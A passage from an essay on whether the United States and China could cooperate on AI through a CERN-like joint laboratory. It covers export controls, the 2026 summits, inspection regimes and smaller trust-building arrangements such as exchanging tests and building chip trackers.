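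Small steps limit what a partner can lose by being cheated. But by Kydd's reasoning, a step with almost no risk reveals almost nothing about a partner's intentions, so the early rounds would build little confidence. The method also works better for sharing computers than for sharing ideas, because if the second company cheats, the first can take back its 3% but not a technique that the other side's researchers have learned.

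China might object to joining a project that its rival had designed. Brundage suggests that America's National Security Agency might test the project's defences, though he warns that this could make the project look like a tool of American intelligence. Chinese officials could fear paying for something that others controlled, as Vannikov did when he advised against joining CERN. China also has its own plan, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Xi Jinping proposed in 2025.

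Brundage compares his idea with the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected. He accepts that his idea could fail in the same way, but thinks the prospects may be better for AI because private companies developed it, whereas the atomic bomb began as a military project.

### How AI differs from particle physics

CERN's founders could choose a field with little military use, but an AI laboratory would have to share technology that armies want. Goldstein and Salib treat AI's military value as the main reason to share the technology. Brundage wants a civilian project, but he calls military use one of the hardest questions and wonders whether to allow some defensive work.

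On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, an American AI company, to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework to give the government early access to new models, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) nevertheless describes the result as licensing in practice.

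If the government will do this to an American company, it is unlikely to let a joint laboratory send similar models to China without strict conditions. The physicists at Serpukhov could replace the laser that the United States blocked, but a joint AI laboratory could not replace the model, because the laboratory would exist to share it. The June controls lasted less than three weeks, so they do not prove that Washington would always refuse, but they show that one member could suddenly cut off what the others had paid for.

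Partners also have less reason to stay if they can copy the results at once. Physicists had to keep returning to CERN or Serpukhov because their experiments needed the accelerators there. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, known as weights, and a country with a copy could leave the laboratory and keep using it, losing only access to later models. The prospect of losing that access might keep the partners together while each new model was much better than the last, but probably not if progress slowed or one of them believed it could continue alone.

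The Centre for Future Generations proposes that the laboratory release less as its models improve, to limit the dangers of copying. The laboratory would publish its early models and license the weights of later ones to selected companies if publishing them became too risky. It would keep the most dangerous weights to itself and let customers use those models remotely. This may be prudent, but it would make the laboratory less like CERN as it became more successful.

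Secrecy would also limit what colleagues could learn about each other. Goldstein and Salib want ideas to leak freely between the American and Chinese staff, as they do at parties in Silicon Valley. Brundage, who worries about defectors and spies, would try dividing technical secrets among groups so that no one person could give them all away. But he recognises that dividing them too much could make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project.

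Chatham House, the London foreign affairs institute, describes a related problem for an international body that studies safety without building the most capable systems. The body would depend on companies for information about models whose designs the companies want to keep secret. Some tests might also require a copy of the model, and the company might fear that a competitor would get it.

Members of a shared AI laboratory would also have difficulty knowing what their partners were doing at home. An accelerator is hard to hide, and its owners usually want to publish what they find. A large data centre is also hard to hide, but an observer cannot tell from outside whether its computers are running a translation service or training a military model. Brundage suggests watching chip sales and looking for scientists who suddenly stop publishing. These clues might reveal a large secret project,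 but not how good its model was.

Some features of AI do favour cooperation. A faulty model developed in San Francisco could harm people in Shanghai, or the reverse, so both countries benefit from better safety research. The production of advanced chips also depends on very few suppliers. One Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of an essential machine, so inspectors could start by counting the machines it sells. However, China is trying to build its own supply chain, which would make these counts less reliable if it succeeded.

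### Talks between Washington and Beijing in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. During the September visit, their governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and create a channel for communicating about incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced the agreement for the Chinese side and said the next round of talks would be in November. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) used the term "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

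On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he also expected the countries to keep competing. A week later, it was unclear who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

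Xi and Trump had different priorities when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) said that they had agreed on basic limits, but Xinhua's account mentions no such agreement. It is unclear from public reports whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place.

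The meeting was friendly, but *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes fresh friction over American restrictions on AI chips. The head of the chip company Nvidia had also just resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen for the summit, thought that the two governments might start with farm trade, which would be easier and could also build trust.

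The governments have not mentioned a shared laboratory in their public announcements. The incident channel could still become a good test of trust, because a government that reports an accident with one of its own models admits a weakness to its main competitor. Agreeing to create the channel carries little risk for either side. It would be much stronger evidence of trust if one government promptly reported a serious failure through it and the other did not exploit the information.

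The dialogue also seems to follow the usual order, in which leaders improve relations before approving technical cooperation. But researchers from the two countries had already been discussing AI for years, and some people think those discussions helped make the dialogue possible.

### Inspection or joint research first

Many people who want international control of AI think a shared laboratory would solve the wrong problem. They believe governments already know enough to forbid the most dangerous uses, and that the main things missing are political will and enforcement. A new public laboratory would start well behind the leading companies and would not slow them down. Merging all those companies might slow them down, but they show little sign of agreeing to merge.

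On this view, governments should first agree on "red lines" that no developer may cross, then create an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both called for such a body. Chatham House also suggests that the IAEA, or the bodies for civil aviation and climate science, may be better models than CERN.

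Governments that distrust each other can accept inspection if it would catch cheating in time. They would not have to hand over their best models or agree on a director and a site. Goldstein and Salib's objection to disarmament is also weaker against a ban on a few dangerous abilities, because such a ban would leave most civilian uses alone. But AI is harder to inspect than missiles or uranium, which inspectors can count or weigh, because the same chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one.

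An institution can be set up before limits are agreed. The IAEA began work in 1957, eleven years before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, and it was already carrying out inspections when the treaty greatly expanded its inspectors' task.

*AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, a 2026 China Focus prize essay by Yaqi Li, argues for starting with research. Li says research cooperation cannot replace agreements between governments, but can give them a common vocabulary and people who know each other. Official cooperation on AI had largely broken down after Trump returned to office in 2025, but contacts between researchers had grown.

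Li's main example is a dialogue between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing. It began in 2019 and has held twelve rounds and produced a glossary of AI terms with parallel American and Chinese definitions. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a separate series of meetings, brought together leading scientists from both countries. In Beijing in 2024 they agreed on five red lines, including one against AI systems copying themselves without human control. The following year, 88 people from 11 countries signed a list of priorities for safety research drawn up in Singapore.

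Private foundations paid for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, which helps explain how it survived a trade war and changes of president. But independence from government also limited its influence. According to China Focus, its American researchers have little contact with the security experts who advise Congress, and there is no mechanism for feeding the glossary into official American standards. Chinese researchers are closer to their government, so their views may reach officials more easily, but their foreign colleagues cannot always tell whether they are hearing an independent opinion.

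Li wrote that no official framework for AI cooperation had followed a meeting between Trump and Xi in 2025, and that none might follow under Trump. The September agreement came sooner than Li had anticipated. The researchers' preparation may have contributed to it, since model testing and shared risks were already on their agenda, but officials could also have got these ideas from their own agencies or from AI companies. To show that the researchers influenced the agreement, somebody would need to find an official who used their work, as historians can do for Velikhov and the American seismologists.

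The two approaches address different obstacles. Technical research on AI could help a government that wants limits but fears its rival will cheat, as the seismologists' work did for Gorbachev. It would do much less for a government that does not want limits. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, so a lack of political will seems to be the larger obstacle in Washington for now.

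### Smaller arrangements

The United States and China could work together on AI safety without jointly owning a laboratory. The options differ in how much each side would have to reveal. Each resembles a different arrangement from the Cold War or the Middle East.

| Option | What each side would reveal | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Glossaries and joint statements by researchers | Its experts' views | Pugwash and the academies' arms control groups |
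| Exchange of methods for testing models | How it looks for dangers | The laboratory directors' seminars that began in Riga |
| Visits by teams that test the other side's models | Some of its models' strengths and weaknesses | CERN's experiments at Serpukhov |
| A common computing centre where national teams take turns | The projects it runs there | SESAME |
| Warnings about accidents | Its own failures | The hotline that linked Washington and Moscow from 1963 |
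| Joint work on ways to inspect chips and data centres | How inspectors could detect cheating | The seismometers in Kazakhstan |

Exchanging test methods is the option closest to what Bessent described. It would be fairly cheap, and each country could use the other's tests on its own models without showing anyone the results. But a good test of whether a model can break into computer networks could also help a rival train a model to do so. The partners would therefore probably begin with tests for less dangerous faults, just as the laboratory directors found it easier to exchange plans than to decide who should build a machine.

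Testing each other's models would require more trust. Brundage proposes that competing companies do this, because many of the best experts work for rivals. Visitors could work on site or use a restricted connection to study a model without taking a copy. If foreign testers found faults that the hosts' own staff had missed, the hosts would have a reason to keep the agreement, as IHEP did at Serpukhov.

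A shared computing centre would be easier to set up if it avoided the most advanced AI systems. Chatham House notes that some safety research, such as studying how models work internally, may not need them. Chinese and American teams could then use models that are already public. But they would have few secrets to protect and little reason to rely on each other, and, like many of SESAME's users, they might rarely meet.

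Joint work on inspection would be the most useful preparation for an agreement. Brundage lists several devices that could help, including location trackers for chips and identity numbers that nobody can alter. American and Chinese engineers could build such devices together and then try to defeat them. If the Americans found a way to make a chip report a false location, the Chinese would learn not to rely on that tracker, and both sides could work on a better one.

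The engineers could first try out the equipment in a data centre that did only harmless civilian work, just as the American seismologists in Kazakhstan began during a pause in Soviet testing. Neither government would have to expose a secret model during the trial, and both would learn how much an inspector could detect before they decided whether to accept limits.
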